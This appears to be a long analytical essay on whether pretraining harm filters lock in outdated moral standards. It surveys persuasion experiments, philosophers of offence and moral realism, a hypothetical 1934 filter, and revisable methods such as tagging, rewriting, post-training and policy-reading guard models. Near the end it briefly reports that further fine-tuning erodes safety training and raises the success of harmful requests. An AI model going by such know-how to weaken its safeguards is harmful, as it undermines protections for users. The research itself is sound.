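All the results of these models depend on α, which is clearly above zero when a chatbot argues for a position. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from fixed rules or from consequences. The participants' judgements moved towards their chatbot's principle. Two weeks later, the two groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and 0.73 in their leaning towards consequences.

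Chatbots can make people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts on a nine-point scale. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.7 over two weeks, and when it argued for leniency, the rating fell from 7.5 to 6.8. A model that keeps an old standard could therefore pull users back toward it whether the newer standard is stricter, as with slurs, or more relaxed, as with mild swearing.

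A model trained on filtered text has no instruction to persuade anyone, and its users mostly ask about things other than norms. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot, which for some of them argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation (0.36). The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject.

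An outdated standard of harm could affect more subjects than one policy does, and for years instead of weeks. But the weekly surveys in the experiment showed no clear sign that the effect accumulated, and people whose conversations offered more openings were not more persuaded. A small α also greatly changes the predictions. If the assistant's influence is a tenth of society's (α = 0.01 with *w* = 0.1), users of even a permanently frozen assistant move at 91% of society's speed.

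There is also some evidence against entrenchment. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident of their political views for up to 21 days, and that an AI instructed to strengthen those views failed to. People who are less sure of an old norm may give it up more easily, though the same doubt could weaken their support for a new one.

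### Other sources, rival models and quitting

People also learn what counts as offensive from friends, colleagues, television and the reactions they get when they misjudge it. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, *w* represents this influence, and a high *w* keeps the lag small. The lag grows if people also get their news through the assistant. When the assistant filters half of what they learn about society, the lag with a fast-learning assistant rises from 0.14 to 0.30.

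The mathematics also assumes that everyone's assistant has the same properties, while real users can choose among rivals. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. But models that differ in persuasiveness can share a standard of harm. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended questions to many models and found that answers from different models were on average 71 to 82% similar. If rival models all learned from corpora filtered with the same classifier, switching between them would not help much.

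Users may stop using a tool that seems dated. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot had argued with them were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they had used it about as much as other participants during the study. Tomašev and colleagues let use decline as *V* and *M* move apart but hold α constant. If influence instead fell in proportion to use, then with the numbers from the worked example and the paper's default for how sharply use declines, the gap behind a frozen assistant would stay below 0.5 and eventually shrink back to 0.1 as people abandoned it.

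That correction works only if people notice the problem. They can compare the assistant's norms with their own more easily than with society's, and an assistant that updates slowly stays fairly close to a user it is holding back. Under the formula, when λ is 0.05, people use the assistant 82% of the time, although they are five times as far behind society as they would be without it.

### Effects on people who never use a model

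A model could also affect norms through what its users publish. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy use of AI shifted essays from taking a side to staying neutral. Campaigners who write with such a tool may therefore make a milder case for a new norm than they intended. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes this kind of influence mathematically, with an AI that alters the opinions people see others express. Developers may then collect the altered text for their next pretraining corpus.

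Speech has changed too. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined science and technology podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 15 departed from their expected trend in usage when it launched, and most of the largest changes were increases.

People can adopt a model's vocabulary without adopting its values. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that as AI assistants spread, entries to programming contests became more alike in their wording but not in their approach to the problem. Wording and values are harder to separate for norms of harm, because people often change a norm by changing which words they use.

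### Telling a lag from a slowdown

Testing a model against the latest survey, as Daryani and colleagues did, can show that the model is behind, but not how it affects its users. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give similar groups of people assistants with either an old or a current standard, and ask both groups to judge the same texts every year. If the two groups' judgements stay together, the old model is out of date but has not held its users back. If the group with the old standard falls behind and then changes as fast as the other, the assistant has delayed the change in their judgements. If the gap keeps growing, the assistant is slowing that change.

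Such a study would have to be large. The share of New Zealanders who objected to a slur for gay men grew by about 1.5 percentage points a year between 2021 and 2025. If an old assistant slowed that growth by a quarter, the two groups would differ by 1.5 points after four years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group, or fewer if they tracked how each person's answers changed.

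It could also miss the most important effect, a slowdown in the change of norms across society as a whole (the last row of the table). In that case, the norms of people without an assistant would also change more slowly, so comparing individuals within one country would hide much of the slowdown. Researchers would then have to compare communities that adopted assistants at different times and check whether the pace of change shifted at each adoption, much as the podcast study looked for a break at ChatGPT's launch.

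The existing surveys show no obvious slowdown. Objection to three of the four slurs in the New Zealand table rose faster per year from 2021 to 2025, as chatbots came into wide use, than from 2018 to 2021. But that is only one country, and without a comparison group nobody knows how fast opinion would have moved without chatbots. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are in the best position to run a proper trial, since they can randomly assign users to different versions and follow them for years.

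## Whether it is wrong to fix a standard that will change

Premise 5 can hold even if models never slow a change of norms, because a model that follows worse or outdated standards may still wrong some of the people it affects. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that a family always consists of a father, a mother and a child, and so leaves out other families. They also warn that efforts to reduce toxic language can make a model work worse for some social groups. A gay teenager who asks an assistant about life in the 1970s might get a thin, evasive answer because a filter removed memoirs of the period. That answer would be unhelpful, but whether it would wrong anyone depends on what makes a standard of harm right or wrong, which philosophers disagree about.

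### Harm and offence

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may interfere with what people do only when it damages the interests of others, not when it merely disgusts them. He thought someone offended by another person's opinion had no better claim against it than a thief has to a purse. His examples included a Muslim majority that bans pork, Spaniards who allowed only Catholic worship because they thought any other kind offended God, and Puritans who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre. All of them were sincere, but Mill's Protestant readers would not have wanted to live under their rules.

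Mill thought the majority is right more often than not about how people should treat one another, because its members can consider how the conduct would affect them. He thought it "quite as likely to be wrong as right" about conduct that concerns only the person who engages in it. If he was correct, standards of offence should contain more mistakes than standards of serious injury, and later generations should revise them more.

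The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave offence more weight. He defined harm as a setback to someone's interests caused by another person's wrongful act (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Limits of Law*). Offence covers states of mind such as shock, disgust and revulsion. In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988), he held that preventing offence is always a relevant reason for a legal ban, though other reasons may outweigh it. He considered how many people the conduct offends, how strongly, and how easily they could avoid it. Against this he weighed how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, whether that person could do it elsewhere, and its value to society.

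The test measures how offended people are, so its result changes when they become less tolerant. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, point out that the test could justify a ban on begging if enough people came to find beggars irritating. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, argues that regulating offence can itself make people quicker to take it.

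Simester and von Hirsch would therefore ban offensive conduct only if it also wrongs somebody. A man who hates bright orange ties has no complaint against a stranger who wears one. He may have a complaint if the stranger wears it to an Irish society's St Patrick's Day ball, where orange, the colour of Protestant unionism, can be an insult. Colours and words get their meaning from convention, but deliberately demeaning people is wrong whatever the conventions are. On this account, the list of insulting words should change as conventions do, while the objection to contempt stays the same.

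Feinberg's test also affects where a developer should apply a standard. Nobody has to look at a page in a training corpus, so the page offends no one there. It causes offence only if a model later repeats its language to a user who did not want it. Offence is therefore a better reason to check a model's output than to delete pages before pretraining. Instructions for making a weapon are different, because they usually endanger people other than the user who asked for them.

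The film and broadcasting records only partly support the idea that standards of offence change more than standards of harm. Objection to slurs, which are closer to harm, changed more than objection to the F-word, and none of these records covers how people judged threats.

### A slur, a blasphemy and a suicide

Shouting "queer" at a child to humiliate him was wrong in 1970 and is wrong now, while a woman who uses the word about herself shows contempt for nobody. But readers can now infer less about a speaker's intention from the word alone. A standard that prohibited contempt, rather than the word itself, would have needed little revision. However, classifiers have to infer contempt from the words, so in practice they can turn this standard into a ban on the word, which would have gone out of date.

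Whether a slur is harmful or merely offensive also depends on the definition of harm. If being treated with dignity is one of a person's interests, a single slur may set that interest back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joseph Raz defined harm as reducing a person's prospects. One insult might not do that, but years of insults at school could.

Nonreligious people see blasphemy as a clear case of offence. A believer may see it as an injury to God, and therefore far worse than bad manners. Mill answered this view with a Latin maxim that injuries to the gods are the gods' concern. A developer who treats blasphemy as a mild offence has taken Mill's side, and will probably satisfy fewer Christians than nonreligious people.

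People in any decade want to protect a vulnerable reader's life, but they may change their minds about which descriptions of suicide endanger it. A passage that names a method might lead one reader to copy it, while the writer's account of surviving might help another. If research showed that a certain kind of description was safer or more dangerous than people had thought, the right label would change even though nobody's values had. Film censors had to make the same kind of adjustment for smoking. Standards of harm therefore also change, but more often because of new evidence or because the concept of harm has widened, as Haslam argued.

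### If there are moral facts

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a standard can be wrong when someone writes it, and keeping it fixed preserves the mistake. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, offers fellow realists two arguments that present-day society is probably making a grave moral mistake without knowing it. He defines a catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and the responsibility of many people. A wrong that involves harm counts as serious only if it is closer to death or slavery than to insult.

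His inductive argument has three premises.

1. People can do grave wrong while sincerely following their society's moral views.
2. Almost every other society has done so.
3. People today are in much the same position to judge their own values as those societies were.

Conclusion: people today are probably doing grave wrong too.

For the first premise, Williams considers Nazis who sincerely believed that they were improving the world. He thinks their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, but would not make their lives any less of a moral failure. For the second, he challenges readers to name another society that did not oppress people over race, sex or religion, exploit foreigners or torture prisoners. For the third, he points to the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but did not see how far they still had to go, though they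 kept slaves and crucified people. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

The other argument does not rely on history. Suppose someone is 95% sure of each of 15 independent beliefs, such as that their country's prison policy is not a moral catastrophe. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The chance is lower if some of the possible mistakes cannot occur together, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. If no two of the 15 mistakes could occur together, it would be 25%. But mistakes can also share a cause, which Williams does not allow for. If the 15 beliefs were either all true or all false, the chance that all are true would be 95%.

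Williams concludes that a society should make it easier to discover and correct its mistakes. The victims of a wrong that others have not recognised are often among the first to describe it, and their accounts may be angry, sexual or violent. A filter that removes those accounts makes the wrong harder to discover. Williams's arguments matter less for lists of offensive words. Because he sets insults aside, his arguments do not show that any such list is badly wrong.

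Williams illustrates how hard it can be to correct earlier choices with American towns that people can get around only by car. The design causes no trouble while everyone drives, but if the country had to give up private cars, it would have to rebuild those towns almost completely. A model's missing knowledge may be similarly hard to restore. Williams wants designers of everything from cities to small appliances to value ease of modification but weigh it against aims such as public safety, a common reason for filtering.

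### How well past errors predict present ones

Philosophers of science have debated a similar induction, from the failure of past theories to the likely failure of current ones. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that anyone who makes this induction must show that our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own. Someone with a better instrument need not repeat the errors of people who had a worse one. Morality has no instruments, but a realist might say that its methods have improved because women, minorities and people from former colonies now take part in debates that once excluded them. That improvement helps a filter only if its makers consult such people, and Jigsaw left no public record of who Perspective's raters were.

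*Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* (2017) argues that people cannot show that their own moral judgement is reliable unless they can explain why those who disagree went wrong. If slave owners defended slavery because they profited from it, people who gain nothing from a similar practice have some reason to trust their own judgement more. If slave owners instead adopted the opinions of everyone around them, people today are just as vulnerable to the same mistake. So is a classifier trained on majority verdicts, because it is designed to reproduce the majority's opinions.

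Another objection does little to weaken the induction. It is that we identify past errors by our own values, so the induction seems to rely on the judgement it gives us reason to doubt. But either our values are right about the past and most societies made terrible mistakes, or they are wrong about the past and we are making a mistake now, though perhaps not a catastrophic one.

The premise about sincerity is easier to challenge. Williams admits that he is not a historian and relies on his own impression that wrongdoers usually thought well of themselves. If many of them knew they were doing wrong, then some past wrongs happened because people ignored good standards, and the historical record is weaker evidence that a written standard is wrong.

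Even if past changes in standards of harm show that today's standards are probably wrong somewhere, they don't show where. Stokes (2017), in *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress*, holds that an account of moral progress must leave room for revision without removing people's present obligations. Developers who expect some of their standards to be wrong still have to decide what to do with, for example, a page of threats.

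### If morality belongs to a society

A moral relativist holds that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or society. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, describe the contrast with moral realism as one between treating moral beliefs more like facts and more like personal preferences. For a relativist, calling a standard "outdated" means only that it no longer fits the people a model serves. The rule based on New Zealand's surveys banned a blasphemous phrase in 2018, allowed it in 2021 and banned it again in 2025. A relativist can say that the rule fitted the public each time, but a realist has to say that it was wrong at least once.

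This view has a practical advantage in that surveys can measure how well a standard fits, but it is hard to choose whom to survey. Davani and colleagues found far more variation between individuals than between countries, and a model with users in both Kenya and Poland may fit neither. A relativist also has little basis for objecting if most people in a society come to approve of abusing a minority in ways they now condemn. On the relativist's view, a model that still treated the abuse as harmful would be out of date. The relativist could treat the minority as a society with its own standards, but would then have no neutral ground for preferring those standards to the majority's.

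### People who had no say

On a procedural view, a standard is legitimate if people arrived at it fairly, whatever its content, and fixing one is wrong because it binds people who had no say. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, notes that a society has no official procedure for amending its morals, as it does for its constitution. He still thinks citizens can change them fairly through argument, persuasion and example, but not through force or fraud. He also thinks a government should not use its power to shape moral beliefs, in either direction, where no harm is involved, because that use of power is illegitimate.

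A company that filters a corpus removes some people's arguments and examples from what the model learns, usually without telling them, although it is not a government and forces nobody to use its model. Neither the memoir's author nor someone who uses the model ten years later had any part in the decision.

Lack of a say cannot be enough to make a decision wrong, because every generation makes choices for the next, including which language its children will speak, and nobody can consult people who are not yet born. The better objection is that the decision is needlessly hard to reverse. Williams makes this objection to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Congress could have asked the states for a power to control alcohol by ordinary law, but it wrote the ban into the Constitution. Voters who had lived under the ban and seen its effects then needed far more than a simple majority to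 end it. A filter is easier to change in one respect, because a developer can use a different one for the next model. But the public may not be able to see what a filter removes, whereas anyone could read the Eighteenth Amendment.

### The case for a standard that stays put

Norms can get worse. An essay in the American magazine Reason accepts that the decline of racism and sexism was progress, but argues that people readily support new evils that build on biases they already have. Someone who thinks Meta changed its rule for the worse in 2025 would prefer a filter that still followed the old version.

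People who expect to be tempted can also bind themselves in advance, which philosophers call precommitment. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A calm majority does something similar when it uses a constitution to protect freedom of worship from a later, angrier majority. Mill thought it quite possible that strict Calvinists and Methodists would one day control Parliament and suppress amusements they disapproved of. Minorities most need a fixed rule when the public would vote to change it, which is when a standard that followed every survey would fail them.

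Stable rules also let people plan. Although Mill wanted great freedom in private life, he thought people needed general rules in their dealings with one another "in order that people may know what they have to expect". The Supreme Court relied on a similar idea when it set aside the findings against Fox and ABC for lack of fair notice. A company that builds a product on a language model may reasonably want the model's standard to stay the same from month to month.

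The English judge Patrick Devlin, whom Feinberg discusses, argued more broadly that shared moral beliefs hold a society together, so the law may protect them as it protects the state. He thought reformers could still change the law eventually, by going to jail to prove their sincerity. In his words, "The law is the anvil on which the hammer strikes." A standard that is slow to change might similarly outlast brief reactions to the news, such as the one that may have influenced New Zealand's 2025 survey.

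### Replies to the case for fixing

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin that a society may need some shared morality without needing the particular one it has. An older version of Devlin's argument held that persecution is a fair test of new religious ideas, and Mill had rejected it as wasteful and ungenerous. Filtering is an even worse test because nobody hears about a deleted page, whereas a reformer who goes to jail can draw attention to a cause.

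People can use precommitment to protect whatever they want, including slavery. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, hoping to prevent a civil war. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have granted that power. Williams argues that even defenders of slavery should have opposed the amendment, since they might have been wrong. He prefers sunset clauses, which end a policy unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it.

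But sunset clauses would not work well for rights. A right to worship is meant to stop a majority from suppressing a religion, so it would give an unpopular religion little protection if it lapsed every ten years unless the majority renewed it. Sunset clauses suit bans better, and a pretraining filter is a kind of ban because it suppresses material. Its defenders can fairly say that removing abuse protects the people abused, as long as the filter does not also remove those people's testimony.

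A pretraining filter also probably could not bind anyone the way a constitution does. The experiments on toxic text gave little sign that deleting it permanently sets a model's attitudes, and a hostile new owner could retrain the model to insult the people it once treated well. If filtering is too weak to lock in a bad standard, the same is true of a good one, so anyone who dismisses the worry about lock-in on this evidence cannot consistently recommend filtering as a lasting protection for minorities.

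The argument from stability has a similar gap. People can plan around a rule only if they know what it is, and most developers do not publish their filters in enough detail for that.

These replies are weakest for conduct that seriously injures identifiable people, where mistakes about the rule are less likely. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense*, a set of course notes, recommends caution where mistakes are likely and harmful to the people a rule restricts, and finds that rules about offence meet both conditions. The notes do not conclude that such rules should be abandoned, and one option they consider is limiting them to a small range of clear cases. A fixed standard also does the least damage in those cases.

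### A filter built in 1934

Suppose someone in 1934 could train a language model on everything in print, and filtered the text by the Production Code, which Hollywood had just begun to enforce strictly. The filter would remove text that ridicules the clergy, depicts a sexual relationship between a Black person and a white person, or suggests homosexuality.

A filter based on Hollywood's Hays Code would have removed much of Chaucer, who mocks a friar and a pardoner, along with *Othello* and Plato's *Symposium*. The greater loss would have been testimony about slavery. Frederick Douglass wrote in 1845 that his father was white and was rumored to be his master. Harriet Jacobs described in 1861 how her master had pursued her since she was a girl. A classifier trained to find sexual contact between Black and white people would probably have flagged both books, regardless of the Code's intent.

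Much of the writing against interracial relationships would have stayed in the data, because a sermon can denounce them without depicting a couple. So the model would have learned about these couples mostly from people who condemned them.

A realist would say this filter was wrong from the start. A relativist could say only that it may have suited the majority in 1934 and later stopped suiting people. The studios dropped the ban in 1956, and in 1967 the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state laws against interracial marriage. On the procedural view, the Code was wrong because it bound Black and gay Americans who had no part in writing it.

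Even a careful developer might not have avoided the mistake without hindsight. Feinberg warned that prejudice can make people recoil from "perfectly innocent activities", and wanted to ban only what would offend almost everybody. That condition is demanding, since only 70% of New Zealanders in 2025 found even the N-word totally unacceptable. But in parts of America in 1934, an interracial couple might have offended nearly everyone a developer would have thought to ask.

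One of Feinberg's examples shows how hard it is to see past the standards of one's time. He borrowed an example in which a rich gay man advertises the pleasures of sodomy on a billboard in Times Square, and thought that even the most dedicated liberal would struggle to defend the billboard. Many people would still object to a sexually explicit billboard, but few philosophers would now make the advertiser's homosexuality part of the example.

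Mill's test would have worked better. Two adults who choose each other do not damage anyone else's interests, and a developer in 1934 could have read that argument in a book that was already 75 years old. Defenders of the ban would have replied that such couples harmed their children or public order, but they would have had to produce evidence, which the Code did not require.

The makers of the 1934 filter could have been sincere, confident and in the majority, so none of this can show that today's filters are right. But the comparison with 1934 does not show that any particular rule is wrong either. A filter that removed only calls for lynching would have been as justified in 1934 as it is now, because those texts threatened people's lives.

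The rules most like the Code remove a subject whether or not the text harms anyone. Examples include a word list that contains "twink" and a prompt that gives the same high score to every call to overthrow a corrupt government. The higher flagging rates for sentences about transgender people may belong with these, though their cause is still unclear. A rule against sharing images of child abuse is unlike the Code's ban on interracial couples because it prevents harm to the children in the images.

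### The illusion of moral decline

An older standard appeals most to people who believe that morals are declining. The psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people consistently describe their contemporaries as less kind, honest and good than people in the past, and they call this belief the illusion of moral decline. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence against this belief in *Time Machine Experiments*. In repeated surveys, people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed fairly stable, and in experiments Americans have become more cooperative with strangers. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about the present, while their bad memories of the past fade faster than their other memories.

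Yakura and colleagues tested whether a conversation with an old model could weaken the illusion. They randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to talk with either OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text. Participants also had to predict how their model would judge four situations, and why. The situations came from old opinion polls. One, based on a 1936 question, was a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her.

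Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

| | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Today's rating minus that rating | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

In the talkie group, the perceived decline disappeared. Ratings of people today hardly changed, so the participants now thought less of people in the past. The proportion who said that people now value morality less than they did a century ago fell from 61% to 41% with talkie, and from 54% to 50% with GPT-5.5. There was also a smaller effect on views of people 20 years ago, about whom talkie has no information. Participants who had lowered their opinion of the 1920s may have adjusted their views of the years in between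 to match.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the training text's age, because GPT-5.5 is also far larger than talkie and has a different style, and participants knew which kind of model they had. Talkie's twin, trained on the modern web, would have been a closer comparison. Yakura and colleagues measured the effect within minutes, so it may not last. Participants who talked with talkie often asked about women, race and homosexuality, where old attitudes differ most from current ones. Talkie's answers may have led them to lower their ratings of the period's kindness and honesty. No one can check whether the new ratings are more accurate, because pollsters did not ask people these questions in the 1920s.

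Talkie was not noticeably more likely than GPT-5.5 to make people reconsider their own values. Some participants did become more aware that values belong to a particular period, and one wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking".

The illusion of moral decline concerns kindness and honesty, not standards of offence. Ofcom's participants seem to have been broadly right about how attitudes to swearing and slurs had changed. So people do not misjudge every moral change, but a general feeling that morals are declining is a poor reason to freeze a standard.

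The experiment also depended on talkie expressing the attitudes of its period. If its developers had used a modern harm filter to remove racist and sexist writing from its training data, talkie would probably have made 1930 seem kinder than it was and given participants less reason to change their minds about it.

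## Ways to keep the standard open to revision

A developer may want a model to know how people talked in 1930 without talking that way to users. Deleting the old text prevents the model from learning this, but some other ways to control what a model writes make a harm standard much easier to change later.

### Filtering only grave and stable categories

The simplest remedy is to filter less. A developer can delete material that is gravely harmful by a standard that has hardly changed, such as instructions for biological weapons, and keep text that is merely offensive. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that the effects of filtering out precise knowledge last, while those of filtering for general harmfulness do not. However, the model also learns from more abusive text, and later safeguards have to limit the effects.

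A narrow category also needs a precise filter. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of documents to exclude one small area of biology, and many of those were presumably harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did and did less damage to other abilities. With token filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing to learn the same amount about medicine. They also found that developers could still teach these models in post-training how to behave when medicine came up. A token filter would remove the shouted word from the memoir and keep the rest, but the model would not learn what the children had shouted.

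*DETER* (2026) adds suppression, in which extra training steps push the model away from predicting the removed text. In its largest test, a filtered model matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of them. With suppression, this took about 2.1 million tokens. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, perhaps because a model can learn the general style of medical writing faster than specific facts. Suppression makes a filter harder to reverse, so it suits information about weapons but is a poor choice for anything that people may come to judge differently.

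### Keeping the text and tagging it

Developers can tag text and leave it in the corpus, so that the model learns which kind of writing goes with each tag. The model then learns P(text | tag), the probability of a text given its tag, rather than P(text), the probability it learns in ordinary pretraining. The developer chooses the tag when using the model.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. They put one marker before sentences that passed a threshold and another before those that failed, then trained a small model (124 million parameters) to predict both the markers and the text. When prompted with the "good" marker, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in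 the ordinary way. Its score was also lower than that of a model trained on filtered text. But the same classifier scored both the training sentences and the output, so the model may partly have learned to avoid words that Detoxify scores highly.

Maini and colleagues scattered a single warning marker through harmful pages, at about 5% of positions. As the model writes, a search method compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests. Without the marker and the search, the combination of rewritten pages, refusals and articles on why such requests are wrong had reduced this figure only to 20%. Adding the marker to an ordinary model during fine-tuning left the figure at about 30%, so the method seems to work much better when it starts in pretraining.

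A tag still reflects the standard used when the data was tagged. If the classifier flags quoted slurs, a memoir that quotes one gets the same tag as the abuse it describes. But the model has been trained on the memoir, so a developer who changes the standard doesn't have to find the missing text. They could fine-tune the model on newly tagged examples, or stop steering it away from the tag. These experiments measured how well tags suppress harmful output, but not how easily a developer can change the standard afterwards. Separate tags for slurs, sex and violence would probably make that easier, since the standards for them have moved in different directions.

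A tag can also record a fact instead of a judgement. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models trained on pages labelled with their source produced less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's web address, and that the effect was stronger than in a model trained without labels. Nobody had to decide during pretraining that Wikipedia was harmless. A page's address and date remain accurate when standards of harm change, and a developer can choose different sources for the model to imitate each year. However, one blogging site may host both a memoir and the people who would abuse its author, and a label naming the site would not distinguish them. The labels may also help less when the prompt omits them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that the benefit then depends on how much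 the prompt reveals about the kind of text wanted.

### Rewriting the text with an explanation

Rewriting replaces a harmful page with a version that explains the harm. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, it protected models better than filtering did. It can also preserve facts that deletion would lose, though how many depends on the instructions. Theirs required every sentence to be safe even when read in isolation, and a sentence quoting the word shouted at the memoir's author could hardly meet that requirement. In their lynching example, the original caption gives the place and year and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The excerpt they print from the rewritten conversation includes none of these facts.

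Explanations added to rewritten pages also reflect the standards of their time. In 1965, a kind editor rewriting accounts of gay life might have explained that homosexuality was an illness and deserved sympathy, because American psychiatrists then classified it as one. A model trained on those pages would have learned both the diagnosis and the sympathy. A developer can limit the damage by storing each original with its rewritten version, the date of the rewrite, and the name of the model that wrote it, but replacing the explanations would still require regenerating the pages and pretraining a new model on them.

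*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides some evidence of how long such explanations last. One model saw reflections throughout pretraining, in the form of short first-person comments that cited numbered articles of a written constitution. The researchers then removed every post-training example that cited any of five articles. The model still cited those articles at 21% of the usual rate, while a model trained without reflections never cited them. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% also had little effect on how well the models followed the constitution.

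This persistence is useful if the constitution is right, but if an article is later amended, the old version might keep turning up in the model's answers. However, the researchers only withheld examples of each article and did not train the model on a contrary one, so the 21% may overstate how hard the old version is to replace. They also found that reflections added only in the last stage of pretraining protected the model from attempts to trick it at least as well as early ones, but barely changed its values. Late reflections may therefore suit a developer who wants the protection without embedding a contested standard deeply in the model.

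### Leaving contested standards to post-training

A developer can also keep the corpus broad and teach contested standards only in post-training, which it can repeat without a new pretraining run. Reflection AI can revise Beam's written safety policy this way. The experiments with 4chan data also suggest that including some abusive text in pretraining can make a model easier to correct.

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, give a theoretical reason to expect revision. They compare training a model to writing a contract whose terms are the rewards for each answer. No contract covers every situation, and a term such as "no harmful bias" depends on what people mean by "harmful" at the time. Human institutions manage with incomplete contracts because norms and courts fill the gaps later. Stanczak and colleagues conclude that a single, predefined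 stage of alignment will not be enough, and they want more people to take part in later stages.

The main drawback is that further training weakens the effects of post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that after finished models were trained on 60,000 further examples about chemistry, the success rate of plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20 and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. A developer can therefore maintain a standard with little extra data by including some of its safety examples in every later update. If the standard is revised, the developer would use the revised examples instead.

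### Guard models that read a written policy

Developers can revise a guard model without retraining the main model, but the guard model screens only what users write and what the main model produces. It can stop the main model from repeating a slur, but it cannot supply what that model would have learned from a memoir that developers filtered out. It therefore works best when the pretraining corpus kept the contested text.

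Guard models differ in how far a developer can change their standard. Llama Guard receives its list of harm categories in the prompt, but Meta trained it on one list. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually test such models on the list they were trained on, so the results don't show how the models perform when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models designed for policies that change. The model reasons about whether a text breaks the policy in its prompt, so a developer can change the standard by editing the prompt.

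In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow such policies. They wrote 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The hardest policies replaced familiar terms with invented ones, so a model could not rely on what it had already learned about safety. The table shows how often each model named every rule that a conversation broke and no others.

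| Policy | Average number of rules | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| The same structure in invented terms | 33 | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

An exact match is a strict test, because each conversation broke about six rules, and a guard model often only has to decide whether to block a message. Newer models may also do better. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained for user-written policies, correctly judged 88.4% of cases with 51 to 100 rules. But a written standard protects quotation and testimony through exceptions, and the guard model's score collapsed on them. Checking one rule at a time recovered most of the loss but required many more calls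 to the model. Zhang and colleagues also found that models sometimes took a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. Such a model would mistake the memoir's quoted slur for the author's insult.

A guard model may follow the old policy even when its prompt contains a new one. *LPG* (2026) warns that models which reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on what they learned about safety in training. If they do, some of the old standard remains in the guard model's weights, and editing the prompt won't remove it.

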